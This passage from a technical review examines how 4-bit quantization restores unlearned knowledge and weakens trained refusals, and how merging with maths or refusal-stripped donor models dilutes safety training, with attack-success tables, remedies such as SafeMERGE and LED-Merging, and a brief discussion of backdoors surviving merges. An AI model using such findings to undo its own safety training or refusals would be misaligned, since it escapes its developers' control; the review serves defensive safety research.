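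| Model | Novels, word for word: 16 → 4 bits | Questions on the novels: 16 → 4 bits | Questions on the wiki: 16 → 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 → 85.3 | 59.4 → 36.8 | 66.9 → 50.5 |
| Never saw the novels | 14.3 → 13.6 | 28.9 → 24.1 | 74.5 → 62.0 |
| Gradient ascent, training on retain set | 0.0 → 17.9 | 2.9 → 33.7 | 44.2 → 51.9 |
| Gradient ascent, prediction penalty | 13.0 → 75.6 | 15.1 → 34.6 | 33.7 → 51.3 |
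| NPO, training on retain set | 0.4 → 66.0 | 13.4 → 31.9 | 58.6 → 53.2 |
| NPO, prediction penalty | 12.4 → 70.9 | 13.7 → 34.2 | 35.1 → 50.4 |

Rounding to 8 bits changed little. At 4 bits, GPTQ and AWQ gave much the same results as rounding to the nearest value, at least on the news articles that make up the other half of the benchmark.

Zhang and colleagues report that unlearning methods with a retain-set constraint left an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. The 83% figure depends on the baseline. Their worked example divides each 4-bit score by the original model's 4-bit score, which rounding has already lowered. Applying this calculation to both kinds of memorization, the four constrained methods and both datasets gives an average of about 86%, close to the published figure. Dividing by the original model's full-precision scores instead gives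 about 62%. The recovery is large with either baseline, but 83% overstates how much of the original model's full-precision knowledge remains at 4 bits.

Three of the four methods had damaged the model's knowledge of the wiki pages, and rounding brought their wiki scores close to the original model's 4-bit score. RMU, which unlearns by disrupting the model's internal activations on unwanted text, is an even more extreme case. It left the model with a wiki score of zero, and 4-bit rounding raised that to 41.8. Random damage should rarely repair a model, so these results suggest that rounding moves the model back towards the original.

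In a test that comes close to measuring refusal, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to reply that it didn't know the answers to a set of questions about famous people. Its score on direct questions was 25.7 at full precision and 47.3 at 4 bits, compared with 76.4 for the original model. On adversarial questions, rounding raised the score from 34.2 to 66.9. Rounding therefore weakened a trained refusal, although the test covered only ignorance about famous people.

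### Do small updates vanish?

Zhang and colleagues argue that unlearning uses low learning rates and retain-set constraints, so it barely moves the weights. The original and unlearned weights then round to the same values, and the two quantized models are nearly identical.

*QUAIL* (Mishra and Mehreen, 2026) measured how much the weights of a Llama-2-7B model changed when it unlearned news articles. The average change was about 0.00003, and 83% of the weights were identical bit for bit. At 4 bits, 99.94% of the weights fell in the same interval before and after unlearning. But that overlap comes from a quantizer that uses one grid for a whole matrix or for the whole model. The whole-model grid has steps of about 0.27, and most weights in such a model are much smaller than that, so almost any two models of this kind would overlap. Practical quantizers set a separate, much finer grid for each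 small block of weights.

The argument also has a gap, which is easier to see with a finer grid. A weight rounds differently once it crosses the midpoint between two allowed values, so a weight already near a midpoint can round differently after a change much smaller than a whole step.

Suppose the allowed values are D apart, the weights are spread evenly between them, and an edit adds a small amount e to every weight. A fraction e/D of the weights then cross a midpoint, and the rounded value of each of those changes by D. The average change after rounding is (e/D) × D = e, the same as the edit. *Understanding the Weight Averaging Mechanism in LLM Training for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) derives the same average in a related setting, and a variance of e(D − e) for each weight.

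Rounding therefore keeps the edit on average but makes it noisy. For an input of n equal entries whose signs match the edit, the total change in one output is n × e, with a standard deviation of about √(n × e × D). The signal-to-noise ratio is

√(n × e/D)

The table takes n = 4,096 and D = 0.0107, which is the step for 16 evenly spaced values between −0.08 and 0.08.

| Edit per weight | Weights in a row that change | Average change | Signal-to-noise ratio, one output |
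|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | about 383 of 4,096 | 0.001 | about 20 |
| 0.00001 | about 4 of 4,096 | 0.00001 | about 2 |

Even the smaller edit is visible in a single output. A rank-one edit like ROME's also changes thousands of outputs in a coordinated way. Summing 4,096 of them along the edit's direction multiplies the ratio by 64, to about 125. Under these assumptions, an update of the size Mishra and Mehreen measured would survive rounding even though it would change only 0.3% of the stored weights.

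This is only a calculation, and real edits depart from it in several ways. Unlearning changes some weights much more than others; the largest change in Mishra and Mehreen's model was 0.0165. At 8 bits, where their global step was 0.0167, the formula predicts that 0.18% of the weights change value, but they found 0.81%. Real inputs match an edit only partly. The ratio also compares the quantized edited model with the quantized original, so it leaves out the rounding error that both share, which is far larger than a small edit and disturbs every layer's inputs.

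The assumption of evenly spread weights fails if the weights already sit on the grid. Every weight is then half a step from the nearest midpoint, and rounding erases any edit smaller than that. This happens in ordinary 16-bit storage. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) calculates that an update must reach about 0.2% to 0.4% of a weight's size to survive being merged into a 16-bit model. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) gives the example of an update of 0.00001, which can't change any weight larger than about 0.004. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) finds signs of this in released models, where 39% of the weights stayed exactly the same through one stage of preference training and 52% through a stage of reinforcement learning. The 83% of identical weights in the unlearned Llama may have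 the same cause. If so, 16-bit storage had already erased many of the changes, and the model still forgot at that precision.

### A small update that survived while behaviour changed

In *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, Masud and Shefa (2026) measured how much of a small update survives rounding, though the update added a harmless preference and removed nothing. They prompted one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to like pandas and had it write number sequences, then fine-tuned other copies on the numbers. The fine-tuned copies gave "panda" as their favourite animal with a probability of about 55%, compared with 17% for controls trained on numbers from a neutral copy. The typical change to each of the model's 6.5 billion affected weights was about 0.00007, the same order of magnitude as in unlearning.

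Masud and Shefa then quantized the students and the unmodified base model to 4 bits and projected the difference between them onto the original update. The update retained 99.8% of its length along its original direction under the HQQ quantizer and 99.4% under NF4, which agrees with the calculation. Yet the preference, measured as the gap between students and controls, grew to about 1.3 times its 16-bit strength under HQQ and shrank to about 0.3 times under NF4.

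The arrangement of the rounding errors seems to matter more than what happens to the update. Shuffling HQQ's errors within groups of 64 weights left the preference at anywhere from 0.22 to 1.58 times its original strength. Kaya found a similar but narrower spread for refusal. A second group of students learned the same preference from text that mentioned pandas openly. Their training changed the weights less, so Zhang and colleagues' explanation implies that rounding should have erased more of the preference. Instead, it stayed between 0.98 and 1.19 times its original strength across the quantizers. The result comes from one model and one preference, but it shows that neither the size of an update nor its survival in the weights predicts the behaviour.

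### Is forgetting fragile?

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, argue that rounding undoes unlearning because forgetting holds only in a small neighbourhood of the unlearned weights, and rounding moves the model out of it. They plot the loss as the weights move in two random directions and find that it changes much more steeply for the forget set than for the retain set.

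This explanation fits better with the update surviving, since the cause would be the total rounding error. It also explains why knowledge returns at 4 bits but not at 8, where the errors are much smaller. It is less clear why leaving the neighbourhood should move a model back towards the original's behaviour, including its wiki knowledge. Perhaps unlearning suppresses knowledge through a finely tuned interference that any noise disrupts, while the underlying knowledge is more robust to noise.

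Two extra builds could separate the explanations without new training. Let W be the original weights, Δ the unlearning update and Q the rounding.

- Q(W) + Δ has the original model's rounding error and the exact update.
- W + [Q(W + Δ) − Q(W)] has full-precision weights and only what rounding leaves of the update.

If the knowledge returns in the first build but not in the second, the update survived and the shared rounding error restored the knowledge. The opposite result would support Zhang and colleagues.

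### Remedies

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, SURE, makes the update larger by raising the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.0001, but trains only the modules, such as attention heads, where the forget loss has the largest gradients. Wang, Deng and colleagues instead rank weights by their squared gradient on the forget set relative to the retain set. During training, they round the matrix rows that contain roughly the top 0.1%, so the model learns to forget despite the rounding. They also update only the layers that matter most for forgetting. The table shows 4-bit results on the news articles for gradient ascent with the prediction penalty.

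| 4-bit model | Removed articles, word for word | Questions on removed articles | Questions on retained articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.2 | 54.4 | 48.2 |
| Never saw the removed articles | 18.5 | 36.0 | 46.5 |
| Unlearned, no remedy | 33.8 | 50.9 | 45.8 |
| Unlearned with SURE | 19.3 | 34.6 | 32.5 |
| Unlearned with rounding in training | 22.2 | 33.0 | 38.9 |

Both remedies bring memorization close to that of a model that never saw the articles, but the model also loses knowledge it should have kept. SURE can do more damage elsewhere. With one method on the novels, it lowered the score on a test of general facts from 6.7 to zero at full precision. The second remedy's success doesn't establish the cause either, because training with rounded weights would also favour updates large enough to cross a midpoint.

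Mishra and Mehreen add a loss that pushes the model's output scores on the forget set at least a set distance from the original model's. They argue that this forces weights across rounding boundaries, but many weight changes too small to cross a boundary can add up to a large change in an output. Their results on news articles show no clear benefit. At 4 bits, the unlearned model's word-for-word score was 24.4 without the extra loss and between 24.2 and 37.0 with it, depending on the settings.

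Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, train LoRA matrices at a high learning rate and merge them into the model before rounding. For NPO on the novels, this cut the 4-bit word-for-word score from 41.2 to 20.3 and raised the wiki score from 50.2 to 58.1. On the news articles, NPO reproduced more of the removed text with LoRA than without it (37.8 against 23.9).

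Their ordinary fine-tuning results also conflict with Zhang and colleagues'. They ran the same four constrained methods on both datasets, and none of the eight word-for-word scores rose at 4 bits. Some of these models had forgotten little to begin with, but two versions of gradient ascent had reduced the score for the novels to zero, and it stayed at zero. They used Llama-2-7B for the novels and Zhang and colleagues used a different model, so whether rounding recovers forgotten text evidently depends on the model or the training settings. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) finds that it also depends on the task, and that removal of specific texts is much less stable than removal of hazardous knowledge.

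### Does the order matter?

A developer can edit a model before or after compressing it. In *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) tested 417 combinations of editing, unlearning and compression, most of them on Llama-3 8B, and applied each pair in both orders. They edited facts in batches of 50 using MEMIT, LoRA and plain fine-tuning. The percentages below are for 4-bit compression and are calculated from the reported error in the better order and the difference between the orders.

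| Editor | AWQ: better order | AWQ: other order | GPTQ: better order | GPTQ: other order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 93% | 92% | 84% | 81% |
| Fine-tuning | 99% | 95% | 79% | 43% |
| LoRA | 100% | 92% | 58% | 21% |

Editing before compression generally worked better when the compression method was GPTQ, while compressing first generally worked better with AWQ. Even when Kolbeinsson and colleagues compressed first, they compressed the model again after editing, so the edit was still rounded. In that order, the weights are already on or near the rounding grid before the edit, where small changes are most likely to vanish. This could explain the large losses with GPTQ, but it can't be the full explanation, because compressing first worked better with AWQ. MMLU scores barely reflected these differences.

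The unlearning tests used WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology and cybersecurity, where guessing scores 25%. With RMU unlearning and AWQ quantization, the model scored about 27% or 28% whichever was applied first, so the unlearning held at 4 bits. With GPTQ, the order changed the score by 18 points, and unlearning first was better. Editing and unlearning can also interfere with each other. Their order changed the success of edits by 40 to 67 points when the unlearning method was gradient ascent with a retain-set constraint, but by at most one point when it was RMU.

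These edits concern facts, and a safety edit might behave differently because it has to work on many kinds of request. Later work on editing compressed models also focuses on facts. For example, *CACHE-UK* (2026) updates financial knowledge in quantized models.

### Small edits and codebooks

With vector quantization, a small edit either leaves a group's index unchanged or replaces the whole codeword. For example, if weights are quantized in pairs and the nearest codewords are (0.2, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.3), the pair (0.30, 0.19) is stored as (0.2, 0.1). Adding 0.005 to the first weight doesn't change the stored pair. Adding 0.02 gives (0.32, 0.19), which is closer to (0.4, 0.3), so both stored weights jump by 0.2 even though the edit touched only one of them.

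In groups of eight, one change of index can move all eight weights. Over many groups, the unwanted movements should mostly cancel, as they do in the scalar case, but a coarse codebook also shrinks the edit. If the weights follow a normal distribution and every codeword is the average of its groups, an edit keeps on average a share of

1 − (mean squared rounding error / variance of the weights)

With an error of 0.09σ², typical of a good 2-bit codebook, 91% of the edit survives. The formula is also correct for a single codeword, where the error equals the variance and none of the edit survives. It assumes a fixed codebook, but AQLM's tuning could shift the codewords towards or away from the edit, since many groups share each one. The noise is also larger than at 4 bits, and the unlearning experiments suggest that noise may do more damage than shrinkage.

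A developer can store the edit separately from the quantized matrix, as with a correction for the refusal direction. Fifty rank-one edits to a 4,096 × 14,336 MLP output matrix, stored at 16 bits, take about 0.25 bits per weight of that matrix. This also works for unlearning with LoRA, but not for unlearning that changes every weight independently. Separate storage protects the update from rounding but doesn't remove the rounding error in the other weights, which is the more likely cause of unlearned knowledge returning if forgetting is as fragile as Wang, Deng and colleagues believe. Anyone who downloads the model can also delete the separate update and get the original knowledge back.

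## What is left of a protected region after models are merged?

Merging deliberately mixes safety-critical weights with those of another model, which may have had different safety training or none, whereas rounding disturbs them as a side effect. How much protection remains after merging depends first on which parent models had safety training.

### Merging rules

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, write the common rules as one formula. If W₀ is the base model and τᵢ is the task vector of fine-tuned model i, the merged weights are

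W = W₀ + λ₁f(τ₁) + λ₂f(τ₂) + …

The rules differ in the coefficients λ and in what f does to each task vector.

- Averaging n models leaves the task vectors alone and sets every λ to 1/n.
- Task arithmetic also leaves them alone but lets the user choose each λ.
- TIES sets the smallest entries of each task vector to zero. At each position it then adds up what is left, takes the sign of the total, and averages only the entries with that sign.
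- DARE drops each entry at random with probability p and divides the remaining ones by 1 − p, which keeps the expected change the same.

Suppose a safety-trained model and a maths model come from the same base. The table shows how far each of three weights moves from its base value. TIES trims one entry from each task vector, DARE uses p = 0.5, and every rule except averaging uses λ = 1.

| Model | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
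|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-trained parent | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| Maths parent | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| DARE, one random draw | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Only safety training changed weight 1, and averaging the two models halves that change. Averaging five models, four of them without safety training, would leave a fifth of it. Task arithmetic and TIES keep the full change to weight 1 here, but at weight 2 the two parents' changes have opposite signs, and TIES discards the safety model's change. The DARE draw dropped the safety change in weight 1, and a draw that kept it would have doubled it to 1.2. These losses and doublings tend to cancel in a neuron's total input, which sums over thousands of weights, but not in any single protected weight.

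The halving doesn't happen if both parents were fine-tuned from the same chat model. W₀ is then the chat model, so the merged model keeps its safety training except where fine-tuning changed it.

### When does a mask keep its meaning?

A mask selects weights with the same role in two models only if the models' neurons match. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that fine-tuning from shared weights preserves this match, because each neuron starts with a role from pretraining and usually keeps it. Models trained separately lack this match because their hidden neurons can be in any order.

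Suppose two separately trained models both follow the earlier toy rule of refusing if 2a − b exceeds 1. In one model neuron 1 carries a and neuron 2 carries b, and in the other the order is reversed. Both refuse the harmful request with a = 1 and b = 0.6. When the two models are averaged, each neuron carries (a + b)/2 = 0.8 and has an output weight of (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. The total is 0.8, which is below 1, so the merged model complies.

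Git Re-Basin (Ainsworth et al., 2023) is the best-known way to match two models' neurons before merging. It searches for the reordering of one model's neurons that brings its weights closest to the other's. For a single layer, this is an assignment problem, which standard algorithms solve exactly. Any mask on the reordered model must be reordered the same way. According to Song and Zheng, the matched models can still differ in the typical size of their activations, which a later method, REPAIR, corrects. Transformers also allow rotations, so reordering alone may not align two of them.

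A common base doesn't guarantee shared coordinates either. If one parent is in the rotated form that a quantization tool produces, its weight positions no longer match the other parent's. If both parents have the same rotation, averaging and task arithmetic give the same merged model as they would without it, but in rotated form. TIES and DARE would give a different model because they act on individual weights.

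If the models share coordinates, the mask still refers to the same positions after merging, but the values there change unless the developer copies them from the safety-trained parent. Copying them may not be enough, as Wei and colleagues' freezing experiment showed. Which positions are protected also depends on the prompts used to find them.

Song and Zheng give a bound that explains why merging usually preserves general ability. If c limits how sharply the loss ℓ can curve, then

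ℓ(average) ≤ ½[ℓ(W₁) + ℓ(W₂)] + (c/8) × ‖W₁ − W₂‖²

Models fine-tuned from one base are close together, so the last term is small. But the bound also depends on the parents' average loss. If ℓ measures failure to refuse and one parent complies with every request, ½[ℓ(W₁) + ℓ(W₂)] is high, and the bound allows a large loss of safety.

### Adding a skill to a safe model

Hammoud and colleagues warned early, in a 2024 paper subtitled *One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, that merging can weaken safety. According to Ma, Shi and colleagues' summary, merging skill models into an aligned model without precautions made the aligned model less safe. To prevent this, Hammoud and colleagues optimized each merge on synthetic safety data.

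Ma, Shi and colleagues studied the effect more systematically by building 120 merged models. They used three chat models as bases, two donors (a maths model and one with its refusals removed), four merging rules and five values of λ. They sent each merged model the same 400 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful only if two judge models agreed that it was. For some models, they also ran an adaptive test on 50 of the requests, in which a program searches for wording that gets the model to comply. The table gives attack success for task arithmetic with λ = 0.6.

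| Base model | Test | Unmerged | With maths donor | With uncensored donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed | 19.5% | 10.0% | 46.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Adaptive | 48% | 28% | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fixed | 17.0% | 7.7% | 30.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Adaptive | 22% | 12% | 34% |
| Mistral-7B | Fixed | 48.3% | 65.0% | 59.0% |
| Mistral-7B | Adaptive | 50% | 54% | 68% |

The maths donor seems to make Qwen and Llama safer, but the researchers attribute most of this apparent improvement to how the judges scored requests for copyrighted text. In Mistral, which refused much less to begin with, both donors raised attack success on the fixed requests.

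The merging rule hardly mattered, as the four rules differed by at most 3.5 points at any λ. However, each merge had only one donor, so TIES had no conflicting signs to resolve, and a weighted average of the base and one donor is the same as task arithmetic. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how the rules compare when several donors disagree, as they do at weight 2 in the example.

Results on the fixed requests did not reliably predict how well models resisted adaptive attacks. Under another adaptive test, attacks succeeded on 66% to 76% of requests for Qwen's maths merges but only 22% to 24% for Llama's, though both had looked safe. Gemma-2-9B merged with a maths donor fulfilled 2% of fixed requests and 60% under the same adaptive test, but the unmerged Gemma was already at 64%, so the weakness came from the base model. The individual figures are rough because there were only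 50 requests. For example, the adaptive rate of 28% for Qwen's maths merge has a 95% interval from 17% to 42%.

### Merging back towards the base model

The simplest test of how dilution affects safety training is to interpolate between a base model and its chat version. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) did this in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* to make chat models less overconfident, and also measured safety. They used ToxiGen, a toxic-language test on which higher scores are safer, and WMDP, the hazardous-knowledge questions, on which lower scores are safer.

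| Share of the chat model | Gemma-3-12B, ToxiGen | Gemma-3-12B, WMDP | Qwen2.5-7B, ToxiGen | Qwen2.5-7B, WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (base model) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 50% | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 70% | 54.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 90% | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 100% (chat model) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

Halving the safety update removes much more than half of its effect. Moving 10% of the way back to the base model erased about 65% of Gemma's ToxiGen gain from chat training and all of Qwen's. Neither test measures refusal, and Gemma's base model and three of its merges all scored 43.2, which may mean that they gave the same answer to every item. Still, scores dropped sharply near the chat model, so it isn't safe to assume that a small dilution is harmless.

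Hu and colleagues argue that the base model sets a "safety floor". Because the base is already public, they say, merging it with its chat version can't add new risk, and the merged model is at least as safe as the base. Their table doesn't quite support this. All nine Qwen merges scored 1.0 to 2.5 points lower than the base on ToxiGen, and all nine Gemma merges showed slightly more knowledge of hazardous subjects than either parent. These differences are small and could be noise.

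A stronger objection is that a base model is hard to use for harm because it doesn't reliably follow instructions. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, the base Gemma scored 19%, the chat model 77% and the 90% merge 76%. The merge follows instructions almost as well as the chat model but has lost much of its measured safety. Users who would otherwise have downloaded the chat model are also worse off with the merge, even if it is safer than the base model.

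The same interpolation can restore safety when the original chat model is the safer of the two models. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) merges a fine-tuned model with the version from before fine-tuning and reports better safety without extra safety data. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2025) interpolates between the weight changes from domain training and those from alignment. It reports much safer medical and financial Llama 3 models with little or no loss of expertise.

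### RESTA and SafeMERGE

RESTA treats safety as one direction through all the weights. It fine-tunes a model to comply with harmful requests, takes the difference between the aligned model and this unsafe one, and adds a multiple of it to the model that needs repair:

W_new = W_fine-tuned + γ(W_aligned − W_unsafe)

It selects no positions or layers, but the models must share coordinates.

SafeMERGE works on layers, which it chooses by comparing directions. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, start from a chat model that someone has fine-tuned with LoRA, and train a second LoRA update on harmful prompts with safe answers. For each layer they compute V, the chat model's weights minus the base model's, and score the fine-tuning update ΔW by

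ρ = cos(ΔW, VVᵀΔW)

which is high if the update writes mostly along the outputs that chat training changed most. Where ρ falls below a threshold, usually between 0.6 and 0.8, they replace the update with a weighted average of it and the safety update. Other layers stay as they are.

The table gives task accuracy and, after the slash, the share of replies to harmful requests that a judge model flagged as unsafe. "Merge with original" is a variant of RESTA that merges the fine-tuned model with the chat model it came from.

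| Build | Llama-2-7B, medical questions | Llama-3.1-8B, maths | Qwen2.5-7B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 55.2% / 5.0% | 73.8% / 11.3% | 54.6% / 14.2% |
| Fine-tuned | 72.6% / 12.5% | 78.2% / 28.3% | 77.0% / 22.1% |
| RESTA | 57.1% / 5.8% | 74.2% / 11.9% | 56.3% / 18.3% |
| Merge with original | 64.5% / 8.1% | 77.1% / 13.5% | 65.7% / 17.7% |
| SafeMERGE | 72.2% / 8.1% | 78.5% / 8.8% | 78.4% / 10.1% |

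RESTA erased nearly everything the models had learned from fine-tuning. SafeMERGE kept it, and in two of the three cases the merged model gave fewer harmful replies than the original chat model. It can do this because its safety update adds new safety training as well as preserving what was there. The general tests were IFEval and MMLU, neither of which measures over-refusal. The paper's Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 23.6% on MMLU, about what guessing would give, so the test can't detect lost knowledge in that model.

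The score ρ also can't distinguish an update from its reverse, because changing the sign of ΔW reverses both vectors in the cosine. An update that exactly undid a layer's chat training would therefore score the same as one that repeated it. The choice of layers does seem to matter, since choosing them by Euclidean distance instead of ρ left Llama-3.1-8B with 17.4% harmful replies and a maths accuracy of 42.1%. But that accuracy is far below even the original model's, so something else may have gone wrong in the comparison.

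### Removing the part that erodes safety

Ma, Shi and colleagues propose a purely directional method, SubSafe-Merge. They take a public copy of the chat model from which someone has removed the refusal direction, subtract its weights from the original's, and keep the main directions of the difference in each layer. If P projects onto those directions, the merge becomes

W = W₀ + λ(I − P)τ

For the uncensored donor in the earlier table, this lowered attack success on the fixed requests from 46% to 18% in Qwen and from 31% to 18% in Llama, and left maths ability intact. But this donor is a poor test because the researchers used its weight changes to define the directions. About 99% of its task vector's squared size lay in those directions, compared with 0.1% for the maths task vector.

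The method has limits with other donors. One donor, whose makers had removed refusals by fine-tuning, had an overlap of only 0.1%, and the method lowered attack success from 47% to 45%. A third donor had an overlap of 32%, and attack success fell from 62% to 42%. A direction taken from one way of removing refusal evidently doesn't cover the others.

In their comparison with SafeMERGE, the two methods did about equally well, but the version of SafeMERGE they tested differs from the one Djuhera and colleagues published. The benchmark's version deletes a layer's update if its overlap with the safety directions is high, whereas the published one mixes a safety update into layers where similarity is low. This difference matters with an uncensored donor, whose changes lie almost entirely along the safety directions but point the wrong way. If the published score were computed with these directions,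 it would rate those changes as safe.

### Masks in a merge

LED-Merging depends on weight positions. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LED-Merging*, compute SNIP scores for each task in both the base and the fine-tuned model, and keep the positions that rank highly in both. They then remove any position that more than one task has selected. If mᵢ is 1 at the positions left for task i and 0 elsewhere, the merged weights are

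W = W₀ + λ₁(m₁ ⊙ τ₁) + λ₂(m₂ ⊙ τ₂) + …

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. In the three-weight example, suppose safety selects weights 1 and 2 and maths selects weights 2 and 3. The merge keeps the safety change in weight 1 and the maths change in weight 3, and returns weight 2 to its base value. A weight that matters for both tasks thus loses both updates.

| Build | Mistral-7B, HarmBench attack success | Mistral-7B, maths | Llama-3-8B, HarmBench attack success | Llama-3-8B, maths |
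|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat parent | 54.8% | 50.2% | 21.5% | 81.1% |
| Maths parent | 46.0% | 75.4% | 42.0% | 79.0% |
| Task arithmetic | 55.8% | 60.9% | 32.0% | 13.1% |
| TIES | 62.0% | 59.2% | 41.3% | 53.0% |
| LED-Merging | 16.0% | 50.3% | 20.8% | 52.4% |
| LED-Merging, shared positions kept | 63.0% | 72.9% | – | – |

The Llama merges also include a code model, and attacks on that model alone succeeded 61.3% of the time. LED-Merging restored the merged Llama to its chat parent's level of safety, but the model's maths accuracy fell well below that of either parent. The merged Mistral was no better at maths than its chat parent, so the maths donor contributed nothing measurable on this test. Keeping the shared positions instead of separating the tasks (last row) restored most of the maths accuracy but removed the safety gain.

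The merged Mistral is much safer than both its parents, which is odd. Returning many weights to their base values may have made it less willing or less able to answer requests in general. Its maths score rules out a complete breakdown, but the safety tests don't include harmless requests, so they can't show whether it fails to answer those too. Ma, Liu and colleagues note that a merged model that no longer follows instructions can look safe.

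Unlike the studies that shield weights from quantization, this one includes a random mask for comparison. With the random mask, the merged Mistral scored 25.6% on maths and no longer followed instructions, so the researchers gave it no safety score. Selection by SNIP clearly helps preserve ability, but the comparison may be unfair. If the team drew random positions separately for the base and fine-tuned models, far fewer positions would appear in both sets than with SNIP, and the random mask would keep fewer changes.

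*Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) also uses masks over weight positions, but resets the marked weights to their values before fine-tuning. The paper studies image classifiers with backdoors, hidden faults that make a model give the attacker's chosen label when a trigger appears in the image. The method learns two masks together, one for weights on which tasks interfere and one for weights sensitive to an artificial trigger.

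When two of six parents had backdoors, the trigger worked on 64.5% of images from the two affected tasks, compared with 70.8% for the most accurate ordinary merge. With four backdoored parents, the figures were 34.0% and 44.5%. Average accuracy fell by less than a percentage point each time. This is an improvement, but most of the problem remains. On one set of satellite images, the trigger still worked 85.6% of the time. Yang and colleagues also found that a backdoor can spread to tasks whose own parent was clean. These results are weak evidence about refusal because they come from image models and concern planted faults that a merge should remove, whereas refusal has to survive the merge.

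### Merging and then quantizing

No published experiment appears to measure refusal in the same merged model before and after quantization, although most downloads of the Darwin merges are of quantized copies. The closest work merges unlearning updates into the model they were trained on, rather than combining different models, and then quantizes the merged model, with mixed results.

Merging and then rounding a model's weights probably does more harm than the two steps do separately, because averaging can shrink a refusal margin without shrinking the rounding error that follows. If a margin falls from three times the typical effect of rounding to one and a half times, the simple noise formula, which is only a rough guide to real rounding error, raises the chance of a flip from about 0.1% to 7%. Small coefficients add another risk, because multiplying a task vector by 0.3 makes more of its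 entries too small for 16-bit storage to record.

The order of merging and quantizing also matters for a safety mask. If a developer merges first and then keeps the masked weights at 16 bits, the mask preserves values that merging may already have diluted. Restoring the safety-trained parent's values before quantizing would avoid this, but those values would be used alongside weights they were never trained with. If the models have already been vector-quantized, the developer would have to expand both, merge them and quantize the result again.

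A basic experiment needs only a chat model and a merge based on it, each at 16 bits and at 4 bits. If quantization raises attack success by 2 points in the chat model and 10 in the merge, merging has made refusal more fragile. An 8-bit copy of each would serve as a baseline, as in Kaya's tests. The merge should include at least two donors that conflict, because a single donor would not test the differences between merging rules.
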